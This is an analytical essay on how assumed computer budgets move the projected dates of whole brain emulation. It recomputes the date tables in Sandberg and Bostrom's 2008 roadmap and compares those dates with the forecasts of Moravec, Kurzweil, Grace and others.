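# How budget assumptions set the projected dates of whole brain emulation

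## How a compute requirement becomes a date

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running that model on hardware fast enough for it to behave essentially as the original did. Nobody has yet done this for any mammal. In their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom projected a date by estimating how much computing the model needs, assuming a budget, and finding the year in which that budget will buy that much computing. Later forecasters adopted this method. Changing the assumed budget can move the projected date by a decade or two.

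In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them, at a chosen level of description. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it doesn't. The report also calls a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

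### Fidelity levels

Most of the cost hides in the words "at some chosen level of description". A modeller can treat a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires, or can divide it into thousands of small compartments and track the chemistry in each. Sandberg and Bostrom numbered eleven such levels, from broad functional modules (level 1) down to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). For each level where they could, they multiplied the number of things to track by the arithmetic each update takes and by the number of updates per second. The result is in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, the usual measure of processing speed. Three levels matter most for the dates:

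| Level | What the model tracks | Updates per second | Processing for one human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | Firing of 10¹¹ neurons and the state of 10¹⁵ connections | 10³ | 10¹⁸ FLOPS |
| 5, electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages, in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10⁴ | 10²² FLOPS |
| 6, metabolome | Also about 100 metabolites and neurotransmitters in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ FLOPS |

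All three figures are for real-time simulation, in which one simulated second takes one second to compute. They are rough, and Sandberg and Bostrom call them "quite debatable". The level 4 total also doesn't match its inputs. At 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, 10¹⁵ connections require 10¹⁹ FLOPS, ten times the printed total. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives about 10¹⁹ for a human-scale model built from very simple neurons. But Sandberg and Bostrom used 10¹⁸ to project their date, so reconstructing their forecast requires that figure.

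Nobody knows which level is enough. Emulation relies on the hope that there is a level below which finer details don't affect what happens above, so a model can leave them out. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop pointed to levels 4 to 6, though two participants thought something coarser might do, and two others suspected that early emulations would need elements from levels 8 or 9. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) draws the level at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology. Eleven years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary biological detail as a central open question. The compute requirement, C from here on, therefore depends on which level is chosen, and it differs by a factor of ten million between level 4 and level 6.

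### Price-performance and decade time

Two more quantities connect C to a year. Price-performance is the FLOPS that one dollar buys. Decade time, written D, is the number of years hardware takes to improve tenfold ("decade" here means a factor of ten, not ten years). The chip industry usually quotes doubling times instead. Multiplying a doubling time by 3.3 gives the decade time, because a tenfold improvement is about 3.3 doublings.

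Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calculated that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 grew by about 49% a year. That makes D about 5.8 years, with error bars from 4.5 to 7.5. Other estimates span a wider range. Sandberg and Bostrom got 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on whether they followed supercomputers or ordinary computers. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated that prices had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer run.

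How fast FLOPS grow depends partly on the precision of the arithmetic. Chips can process 16-bit numbers much faster than 64-bit numbers, though less precisely, and manufacturers have put most of their effort into 16-bit speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. The corresponding decade times are 4.8 years for 16-bit and 6.8 to 12.6 years for 64-bit. These are speeds per chip, and chip prices also rose, so speed per dollar grew more slowly. The precision a brain model needs therefore affects which D the forecast should use.

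### The conversion

Say that in a starting year t₀ one dollar buys p₀ FLOPS. A budget of B dollars then buys p₀ × B FLOPS. That amount grows tenfold every D years, so by some later year t the same budget buys

p₀ × B × 10^((t − t₀)/D).

The emulation becomes affordable when this reaches the requirement C. Set the two equal, divide both sides by p₀ × B, take the base-10 logarithm and multiply by D:

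t = t₀ + D × log₁₀( C / (p₀ × B) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the factor by which today's affordable machine is too slow. The logarithm expresses that factor in powers of ten, and each power of ten adds D years to the wait. If the resulting date is earlier than t₀, the budget could already have bought a fast enough machine.

Some round, invented numbers make this concrete. In year 0 a dollar buys 10¹⁰ FLOPS, the requirement is 10²⁰ FLOPS, and hardware improves tenfold every 5 years. Now change only the budget:

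| Budget | What it buys in year 0 | Shortfall | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10¹⁶ FLOPS | 10,000 times | Year 20 |
| $10 million | 10¹⁷ FLOPS | 1,000 times | Year 15 |
| $100 million | 10¹⁸ FLOPS | 100 times | Year 10 |
| $1 billion | 10¹⁹ FLOPS | 10 times | Year 5 |
| $10 billion | 10²⁰ FLOPS | None | Year 0 |

Every tenfold rise in the budget brings the date forward by D, which is five years here. Doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million brings it forward by only a year and a half. These gains grow in proportion to D, so a larger budget makes more difference when hardware improves slowly. If hardware took ten years to improve tenfold, the dates in adjacent rows would be ten years apart.

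A tenfold fall in the compute requirement C has the same effect on the date as a tenfold rise in the budget B, because the formula uses only the ratio C/B. In the roadmap's figures, Level 5 on a million dollars needs 10²² / 10⁶, or 10¹⁶ FLOPS per dollar. Level 6 on a billion dollars needs 10²⁵ / 10⁹, which is also 10¹⁶. On any given hardware trend these two projects get the same date, though they rest on different guesses about biology and funding. A forecast that gives only the year omits the information needed to tell them apart.

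Like a larger budget, a slower emulation brings the date forward. Running at a tenth of real time takes a tenth of the FLOPS, which makes the project affordable D years earlier. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion highly simplified neurons at 1/120th of real speed, using a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. By the formula, a slowdown factor of 120 is worth about 2.1 decade times. The formula fits this example awkwardly, because Schons attributes the slowness mainly to chips waiting for messages from one another, which FLOPS don't measure.

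The formula also works for memory, with bytes in place of FLOPS and memory's own decade time. Sandberg left memory out of his 2014 model because he expected storage to be sufficient many years before processing was. That assumption looks less safe now. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized models, and the memory on the chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied took about eleven years to grow tenfold. If the two calculations give different years, the projected date is the later one.

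Sandberg credits the method to the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested finding where the rising curve of affordable computing crosses the requirement. In Sandberg's version, the curve eventually flattens instead of staying exponential, since physics must limit computing somewhere. It may therefore never reach C, as happened in 20% of the scenarios in his main run. A bigger budget could then determine whether an emulation ever becomes affordable, as well as when. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to an earlier version on his blog Overcoming Bias, found it wildly implausible that computing costs would soon stop falling for good, and also objected to a budget that never grows with the economy.

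The calculation gives a date only for the computer. Sandberg's model also requires a scanner that can handle a whole human brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, so emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready. Forecasters call a scenario hardware-limited when the computer is last. In any other scenario, a larger computer budget does not change the emulation date.

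### What goes in for B

Three budgets recur in the forecasts. The first is a million dollars for a single computer, a fixed and fairly modest sum. The second is whatever the world's fastest supercomputer costs. Forecasters take its speed from a ranking such as the Top500 list and extend the trend in top speeds without stating a price, so the implied budget can rise over time. The third is a national megaproject of a billion dollars or more, and Sandberg and Bostrom called theirs a "Manhattan project".

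Choosing among them is partly a matter of deciding which event to date, and people often run three events together.

The earliest date is when anyone could first afford an emulation. Here B is the most that any government or company would spend on the computer without needing to earn the money back. A single emulation is enough, even if it runs slowly.

The next milestone is the first emulation that a single laboratory could afford, either with a grant or by sharing someone else's machine. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a serious project would very likely have access to one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and they estimated that the 500th-fastest cost around $10 million. The million-dollar machine is a more cautious estimate of what the same kind of buyer could afford.

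The third date is when an emulation becomes cheap enough to compete with human labour. Here B depends on wages, not on funders' decisions. AI Impacts estimated that a person costs very roughly $100 an hour and that hardware lasts about three years. This justifies paying $2.6 million for a machine that does one person's work day and night, or about $620,000 if it works a 40-hour week. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a much lower figure of about $1,000. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, couldn't see why, since a $1,000 brain working office hours for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour. She used a million dollars, and that change alone made her date "a bit over a decade earlier" than his.

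Grace also applied the labour test to the roadmap's three requirements. She estimated that, at 2015 prices, the hardware cost about $100,000 an hour for level 4, $1 billion for level 5 and $1 trillion for level 6. If prices fell tenfold every four years, an emulation would cost the same as a $100-an-hour human in 2027 for level 4, 2043 for level 5 and 2055 for level 6.

The second and third dates are easy to confuse because a budget of a million dollars could be used to set either. It is a plausible equipment budget for a laboratory, and Sandberg also describes it as roughly the price at which an emulation starts to compete with people. The first date is much further from the third. A billion-dollar computer that lasts three years costs about $38,000 per hour of use, excluding electricity, so a megaproject could produce a working emulation that would be far too expensive to employ. The hourly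 cost would fall to $38 after three tenfold drops in the price of computing, which would take about 17 years on Epoch AI's current trend.

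## The budgets in the 2008 roadmap's tables

Sandberg and Bostrom dated the fidelity levels in two tables, one for memory and one for processing. Each date is given as the "earliest year" in which $1 million would buy enough hardware. To bracket the answer, they based one column of dates in the processing table on a cautious trend for commodity computers and another on an optimistic trend for supercomputers. The commodity dates follow from a budget of $1 million, but the supercomputer dates follow only from a budget of $100 million.

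Here are the entries for levels 3 to 6. Level 3 models 10⁸ populations of neurons, joined by 10¹³ connections, rather than individual neurons.

| Level | Memory, terabytes | Year (memory) | Processing, FLOPS | Year (commodity computers) | Year (supercomputers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, population model | 50 | Present | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4, spiking neural network | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
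| 5, electrophysiology | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | 1,000,000 | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Each memory figure is the number of items to store multiplied by the bytes each one takes. At level 4, each of 10¹⁵ connections takes eight bytes, four to record where it leads and four for its current state. Level 5 stores ten one-byte variables for each of 10¹⁵ compartments. This takes only a quarter more memory, so the two levels share a memory date of 2019, although level 5 needs 10,000 times the processing. At every level in the table, the processing date is the same as or later than the memory date, so processing sets the forecast.

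A note under each table corrects the dates for a "Manhattan project" that spends a billion dollars. The label describes a very large effort and is not a cost estimate. A billion dollars is a thousand times the tables' million, or three factors of ten, so each correction is three decade times. This makes the dates earlier by 14.4 years for memory (3 × 4.8), 19.1 years for commodity computers (3 × 6.37) and 11.1 years for supercomputers (3 × 3.7).

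Sandberg and Bostrom used the same arithmetic for animals. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, so they projected a mouse emulation 19 or 11 years before a human one on the same budget. By their estimate, a mouse emulation becomes affordable on a budget of $1 million in the same year as a human emulation on a budget of $1 billion.

### Three measures of hardware

Appendix B of the roadmap has three formulas for the computing a project could obtain. The one for commodity computers, meaning ordinary machines sold off the shelf, is

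MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007)/D), with D = 5.6 years.

An MFLOPS is a million FLOPS, and dollar amounts are in 2007 dollars. The factor of 0.88 is needed because most of the historical data gave speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. A dollar bought about 1 MIPS in 2007, a figure that had been growing tenfold every 5.6 years. Sandberg and Bostrom compared machines for which they had both measurements and found that FLOPS grew a little more slowly than MIPS. At this slower rate, the number of FLOPS a dollar buys grows tenfold every 5.6/0.88, or about 6.4, years.

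The roadmap gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the trend's 5.6-year figure. With those limits, the formula produces a level 4 date between 2029 and 2062, and a thousandfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by 12 to 30 years.

An earlier part of the same appendix gives a more pessimistic calculation, which the table doesn't use. It converts the total MIPS the budget buys to FLOPS by raising that total to the power 0.8, so ten times the budget buys only about 6.3 times the FLOPS. Under this calculation, level 4 on a million dollars arrives in about 2055 instead of 2042, and raising the budget from a million to a billion saves 16.8 years instead of 19.1.

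The next formula drops price altogether and follows the speed of the 500th machine on the Top500 list:

FLOPS = 8.996 × 10⁶ × 10^((t − 2008)/D), with D = 3.92 years.

The unit in this formula should be MFLOPS. As printed, the formula would make the 500th-fastest computer capable of only nine million operations a second, when a dollar's worth of commodity hardware could do about two million. TOP500's *Highlights* (2008), published with the June list, put the entry level at 9.0 teraflops, or nine trillion FLOPS, which is 8.996 × 10⁶ MFLOPS after rounding. The error doesn't affect the tables, because neither column of processing dates uses this formula.

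The last formula is the one behind the optimistic column. It gives price-performance for supercomputers:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/D), with D = 3.7 years.

Supercomputer prices are seldom published, so Sandberg and Bostrom took the starting value from a single machine, Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory. In May 2008 it became the first computer to sustain a petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOPS) on Linpack, the standard benchmark for the Top500 list, with a measured speed of 1.026 petaflops. Sandberg and Bostrom put its price at about $100 million, which gives 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar.

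The speed is well documented, although a footnote in the roadmap gives it as 1.7 petaflops. Sources disagree more on the price. *No Surprise* (Ferguson 2008) also gave $100 million, while *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson 2008) reported around $130 million. OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*, the US Department of Energy's own account, put all phases of the project at approximately $120 million. These discrepancies have little effect on the dates, since a price of $130 million lowers the starting ratio by less than a quarter and delays every date by about five months.

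A bigger doubt is whether one machine can represent supercomputers in general. The appendix gives prices for two other machines. Microwulf, a "personal supercomputer" from 2007, cost $48 per gigaflops (a billion FLOPS), and a Sun mainframe with a base price of $511,385 cost at least $496 per gigaflops. Roadrunner cost about $97 per gigaflops. Starting from Microwulf's ratio would make the projected dates about a year earlier, and starting from Sun's would make them about two and a half years later.

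The growth rate is less well supported than the starting value. Sandberg and Bostrom got their rate, a tenfold increase every 3.7 years, by fitting the speeds of Top500 machines from 1993 to 2008, and they note that this data doesn't include prices. They suggest that supercomputers had been speeding up faster than single-processor systems because the number of processors in each machine was rising exponentially. But more processors normally cost more. If part of the rise in speed came from bigger purchases, the speed that a fixed sum could buy was growing more slowly than that rate, and every date in the supercomputer column is too early.

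### Recomputing the columns

All the dates in this part are arithmetic from the roadmap's own formulas, using the conversion explained earlier.

For level 4 on commodity computers, the steps are:

1. In 2007, $1 million buys 2.33 × 10⁶ MFLOPS, which is 2.33 × 10¹² FLOPS.
2. The requirement is 10¹⁸ FLOPS, so the machine is too slow by a factor of about 429,000, or 5.63 factors of ten.
3. At 6.36 years for each factor of ten, the wait is 35.8 years.
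4. Adding that to 2007 gives 2042.8.

The table has 2042, so it seems to drop the fraction instead of rounding. The same is true of levels 3, 5 and 6, where 2023.75, 2068.30 and 2087.39 are printed as 2023, 2068 and 2087. This column is clearly based on a budget of a million dollars.

Now the same steps for level 4 on supercomputers:

1. In 2008, $1 million buys 10.26 × 10⁶ MFLOPS, which is 1.026 × 10¹³ FLOPS.
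2. The shortfall is a factor of about 97,500, or 4.99 factors of ten.
3. At 3.7 years for each, the wait is 18.5 years.
4. Adding that to 2008 gives 2026.5.

To reach the printed year of 2019, the machine bought in 2008 has to run at 1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, a hundred times faster. That is the speed of the whole of Roadrunner, which cost $100 million. The shortfall is then a factor of 975, or 2.99 factors of ten, which takes 11.06 years to close.

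The other levels show the same pattern. This table includes decimals only so that readers can check the match with the printed years, and they have no meaning as forecasts.

| Level | Formula at $1 million | Formula at $100 million | Printed under "$1 million" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2015.36 | 2007.96 | 2008 |
| 4 | 2026.46 | 2019.06 | 2019 |
| 5 | 2041.26 | 2033.86 | 2033 |
| 6 | 2052.36 | 2044.96 | 2044 |

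Dropping the fraction of a year makes the $100 million dates match the printed dates for levels 4, 5 and 6. They also match for levels 7 to 10 (2048, 2052, 2063 and 2111), the only finer levels for which the roadmap prints a date. The level 3 date falls a couple of weeks short of 2008. The source of the printed level 3 number is Roadrunner, which the entry's footnote cites as evidence of what $1 million could buy, although the machine cost around $100 million.

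The difference between the two budgets is a factor of 100, so it is worth two decade times, or 7.4 years, at every level.

The memory column doesn't seem to have this problem, though it is harder to check because Sandberg and Bostrom gave a chart and a decade time for memory but no formula. Their dates imply that the budget bought about 38 terabytes in 2008. A $1 million budget would put the price at about $26 a gigabyte, which is believable for the time, while a $100 million budget would put it at an implausible $2,600.

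### Can the printed dates be defended?

Neither the pages around the tables nor Appendix B explains the supercomputer column. The most likely cause is that the calculation used Roadrunner's full speed when it should have divided that speed by 100.

On a more charitable reading, the printed dates describe a million-dollar machine, but that requires computing in 2008 to have cost about $1 per gigaflops. Sandberg and Bostrom mention two ways to get near that price. They say custom-built hardware could probably improve performance per dollar by at least a factor of 10 to 100, and a factor of 100 would be enough. They also mention a debate over whether consumer graphics chips should count as costing about $0.20 per gigaflops. At that price, a million dollars would have bought five times Roadrunner's computing power.

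However, the roadmap presents both as possible gains on top of its estimates. The remark about graphics chips applies only if an emulation can be made to run on such special-purpose hardware. And if the column were based on cheap chips, its starting value would have come from their price, but that value matches Roadrunner's speed to within rounding. The charitable reading shows that 2019 was not an absurd date for a million-dollar budget, but it doesn't show that the roadmap derived that date.

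Sandberg didn't reuse the formulas in his 2014 simulation, which used different hardware data and drew its budgets at random. Grace (2015) used the roadmap's conversion between MIPS and FLOPS and noticed that FLOPS was printed where MFLOPS must have been meant, the same kind of error as in the formula for the 500th machine. But she accepted the dates as labelled, writing that Sandberg and Bostrom had predicted enough hardware for "a $1M project" between 2019 and 2044 on one trend, or between 2042 and 2087 on the other.

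Her forecast fits the recalculated dates better than the printed ones. She thought her dates of 2027, 2043 and 2055 for levels 4 to 6 were basically in line with the roadmap. Her test was whether an emulation would cost the same as a $100-an-hour worker, which implies a budget of about $2.6 million, close to the roadmap's. With a true $1 million budget, the formula gives 2026, 2041 and 2052, one to three years earlier than her dates. The printed supercomputer dates are eight to eleven years earlier than hers.

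The agreement is only a modest check, since she used the roadmap's requirements and a similar decade time of four years. But she estimated hardware prices in 2015 independently, and her estimate is within about a factor of two of the Roadrunner formula's prediction for that year. The formula had therefore held up reasonably well when applied to the right sum of money.

### What changes when the budgets match

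The two processing columns look like a measure of how much the choice of hardware trend matters. At level 4 they are almost 24 years apart, from 2019 to 2042. Part of that distance is a difference in budget, and the formulas allow the rest to be divided up as well:

| Source of the gap at level 4 | Years |
|---|---|
| Budget: $100 million instead of $1 million | 7.4 |
| Starting price: Roadrunner gave about three times as many FLOPS per dollar as commodity machines in 2008 | 3.1 |
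| Growth: tenfold every 3.7 years instead of every 6.4 | 13.3 |

The budget accounts for a smaller share at the finer levels, because projections that assume different growth rates have longer to diverge. It accounts for 7.4 of about 34 years at level 5 and 7.4 of about 42 at level 6.

Giving the commodity buyer $100 million too would also make the budgets equal. That brings the level 4 commodity date forward by two of the longer commodity decade times, from 2042 to 2030, and leaves a gap of only 11 years. The budget mismatch therefore accounts for 7.4 or 12.7 years of the original gap, depending on which budget the reader holds fixed. Either way, someone who takes the two columns as a range for a million-dollar project gets an early date based on a machine that such a project couldn't have paid for at Roadrunner's prices.

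The billion-dollar correction is further off. The instruction under the table is to subtract 11.1 years, which is right when the budget rises from $1 million to $1 billion. But the printed supercomputer dates already assume $100 million, so raising the budget to $1 billion multiplies it by ten and moves the dates only 3.7 years earlier. Subtracting 11.1 years from them gives the dates for a $100 billion project.

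| Level | Formula at $1 million | Formula at $1 billion | Printed date minus 11.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2026 | 2015 | 2008 |
| 5 | 2041 | 2030 | 2022 |
| 6 | 2052 | 2041 | 2033 |

Level 4 shows how large the error is. According to the printed instruction, a government with $1 billion could have bought enough computing power to run a spiking model of a human brain in real time in about 2008, the year the roadmap came out. Running that model takes 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or about 975 Roadrunner supercomputers. At $100 million each, they would have cost about $97 billion, and $1 billion would have bought only ten of them.

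The dates in the commodity column actually assume a budget of $1 million, so they need no such correction. Subtracting 19.1 years from them gives the same dates as the formula does for $1 billion, which are 2023 for level 4, 2049 for level 5 and 2068 for level 6.

The roadmap's formula for the 500th-ranked machine is another guide to what a laboratory might expect, although Sandberg and Bostrom never converted it into dates. With the unit corrected, it reaches level 4 in 2027, level 5 in 2043 and level 6 in 2055, which happen to be the years Grace reached by a different route. Sandberg and Bostrom priced that machine at around $10 million, yet it reaches these levels slightly later than the supercomputer formula does on $1 million, because nine teraflops for $10 million is poor value. That is about $1,100 per gigaflops, compared with about $97 for Roadrunner.

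At Roadrunner's price per teraflop, nine teraflops would have cost about $880,000. Either the $10 million estimate was too high or buyers lower down the list paid much more per teraflop. In the second case, a tenfold difference in price-performance between two real machines offsets a tenfold difference in budget.

Roadrunner was also an unusual machine to calibrate on. In June 2008, TOP500 listed the runner-up, another IBM system, at 478.2 teraflops, less than half Roadrunner's speed. Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that Roadrunner seemed to break the earlier trend, and took this as a hint that the very largest systems might be improving faster than smaller ones. It could equally mean that their starting point was an unusually good year. OSTI attributed Roadrunner's relatively low cost to off-the-shelf components, including technology from game consoles. A $100 million machine with the runner-up's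 speed would have made every supercomputer date 1.2 years later, on top of the 7.4 years from the budget.

The roadmap's main conclusion still holds after the recalculation. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. On the supercomputer trend, the level 5 date moves from 2033 to 2041 for a true million dollars, which is still nine years before mid-century. On the commodity trend, the date for that budget was already after mid-century, and even a billion dollars only brings it forward to 2049. The conclusion does change for level 6, where an emulation also has to track metabolites, because the supercomputer date moves from the printed 2044 to 2052.

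## The million-dollar machine and other small fixed budgets

The roadmap's supercomputer formula, applied to an actual million dollars, gives 2026 as the year when a spiking model of a human brain becomes affordable. It is now 2026, and the model still needs between 12 and 780 times more computing than a million dollars buys, depending on the chip and the precision of the arithmetic.

Even if the forecast had come true, it would not have given the date of the first emulation, because a group that badly wanted to be first would spend more than a million dollars on the computer. A million dollars is closer to the price at which thousands of organisations could each buy more than one emulation. Smaller budgets correspond to later stages of adoption, when a small firm could own an emulation for $10,000 and, later still, a household could own one for $1,000.

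### A million dollars set against a wage

Sandberg doesn't derive his estimate that an emulation starts to compete with people at about a million dollars. A simple test is to spread the purchase price over the hours the machine works before it needs replacing:

| How much the emulation works | Cost per hour if the machine lasts 3 years | If it lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Day and night | $38 | $23 |
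| 16 hours a day | $57 | $34 |
| 40 hours a week | $160 | $96 |

These figures leave out electricity and staff, and they assume that the emulation gets as much done in an hour as the person it replaces.

Grace justified her own million-dollar budget by supposing that the machine replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years. At that wage, a million dollars buys 20,000 hours of work, or about 18 hours every day. That is reasonable for a computer program but demanding for a faithful emulation of a human brain, which would presumably get tired and need sleep. Simulating a sleeping brain takes roughly as much computing as simulating a waking one, so the owner would pay for those hours too.

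Sandberg's figure therefore holds up for well-paid work. A million-dollar emulation that works long hours costs less than a $100-an-hour professional, but it undercuts a $25-an-hour worker only if it runs day and night for five years. Lowering the wage from $100 an hour to $25 cuts the affordable budget to a quarter, which delays the date by only about three and a half years at the rate of hardware improvement that Epoch AI measured.

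### Moravec's shrinking budget

Hans Moravec forecast human-level robots for decades, repeatedly lowering the budget he assumed. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, proposed a crash programme that would wire together millions of the new microprocessors and might succeed in ten years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he admitted that the article "implausibly called for someone to invest billions of dollars" in hardware that might produce one humanlike machine. His updates forecast human-level performance from multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years. By 1988 he was forecasting it for personal computers in forty years, and in 1998 for thousand-dollar computers, again in forty years.

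*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives enough detail to separate the effect of the budget from that of the computing requirement. In the 1970s Moravec thought that doing the brain's work would take 10¹² operations a second, and that an Apollo-scale effort could supply them for a few billion dollars. By the late 1990s he had raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ and expected a $1,000 machine to meet it by about 2030, some 42 years after the 1988 date his first article implied.

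His 1970s chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, the hundredfold rise in the requirement adds ten years, and cutting the budget from about $3 billion to $1,000 adds another 32. The real trend wasn't that steady, so the neat total is partly luck, but the smaller budget clearly accounts for most of the delay.

Moravec had reason to cut the budget, because AI researchers were getting cheaper machines. Moravec (1998) traces the decline in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. In the mid-1960s, defence money gave AI laboratories access to $10 million supercomputers. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. By the 1990s, many researchers were using personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Computing became cheaper about as quickly as budgets fell, so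 from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect.

This history is awkward for the conversion formula, which holds the budget B fixed while price-performance rises. If B instead falls tenfold every decade, the computing a project can afford never increases, and the projected date keeps receding. Moravec thought the decline had ended around 1990, because prices per machine couldn't fall much further.

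Moravec's requirement is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not for emulation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, whose edge and motion detection he estimated a computer could match with 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he multiplied up to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Shared among 100 billion neurons, that is 1,000 instructions a second each, which he said was probably not enough to simulate a real neuron. The roadmap's level 4 needs 10,000 times as much computing power as his total.

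The projected dates for a $1,000 computer also vary. The essay puts suitable machines in the 2020s, the preface implies 2038, and the 2004 account gives about 2030. Moravec later remembered the budget in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, as $10,000, but the book projects the required 10¹³ operations a second in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 and in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010.

The supercomputer half of that forecast came true early. Moravec notes that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10¹³ operations a second.

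### Kurzweil's thousand dollars

The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed the same small budget but a larger computing requirement. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives a separate date for each kind of buyer, projecting that supercomputers would be powerful enough by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020.

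By 2005 Kurzweil had two requirements as well, which Rathi (2022) summarises in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Simulating every synapse would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, but 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Kurzweil's dates use the lower figure. The higher one is closer to emulation and equals the level 4 total calculated from the roadmap's own inputs. Kurzweil took price-performance to be doubling about every year, so on his trend the thousandfold difference adds ten years. A $1,000 computer would meet the lower requirement around 2020 and the higher one around 2030.

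Rathi judged that Kurzweil's prediction for 2020 had come true, citing Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a speed of 488 petaflops, nearly 50 times the lower requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOPS. But Fugaku cost around a billion dollars, and the 2020 date was for a machine costing a thousand dollars. Rathi adds that nobody can yet use such hardware in an ordinary, accessible way, which in effect concedes that the thousand-dollar machine had not arrived. Fugaku can confirm only the supercomputer forecast, and the fastest machines had already passed 10¹⁶ FLOPS in 2011.

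### Thresholds in dollars per hour

Some later forecasters start from an hourly cost instead of a purchase price. They still have to assume how long the machine lasts and how much it runs, so every hourly threshold implies a budget. AI Impacts used a threshold of $100 an hour, which implied a budget of $2.6 million. It estimated the brain's computing at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, using a benchmark of how fast computers pass information between their parts, and estimated that a dollar bought 0.3 to 30 billion FLOPS in 2017.

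AI Impacts combined the extremes of those ranges and found that hardware would match a brain's cost sometime between 2003 and 2058. Overall, it gave a 30% chance that this had already happened by 2017, a 45% chance that it would happen between 2017 and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would happen later.

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range of costs too wide to settle much. It spreads the purchase price over five years instead of three and uses estimates of the brain's computing from 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, which puts the cost anywhere from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. At the low end, enough hardware to match one brain costs about $100,000, so a buyer with a million dollars could already buy enough for ten.

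Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, chose a stricter threshold of $25 an hour. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, but use the brain as their best guide to how much computing AGI needs, which they estimate at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS. At $25 an hour, three years of continuous use pays for a machine costing about $660,000, and five years pays for one costing $1.1 million, so their threshold is roughly the million-dollar budget expressed as an hourly wage.

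"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimated that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and projected no more than about a 100-fold improvement over the next 15 years. At that pace, hardware would match the brain in about 2060. The paper still gave a 16% chance that running an AGI would cost less than $25 an hour per human equivalent by 2043, partly because an AGI might need far less computing than a brain does. An emulation has much less room for that saving, since it has to reproduce the brain's own workings at whatever level of detail turns out to matter.

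### The same forecasts at a million dollars

The last column shows the date each forecast would give for a budget of $1 million, keeping its own requirement and hardware trend. The trend for Moravec's 1988 book comes from its two dates, which are about 20 years apart for budgets that differ by a factor of 10,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a probability instead of a year, so their date is extrapolated from their central figures.

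| Forecast | Operations per second | Original budget | Original date | Years per tenfold gain | Date at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 book | 10¹³ | $1,000 | 2030 | 5 | 2015 |
| Moravec, 1998 essay | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s | 3.3 | 2010s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2020 | 3.3 | 2010 |
| Grace, levels 4 to 6 | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | $2.6 million | 2027 to 2055 | 4 | 2029 to 2057 |
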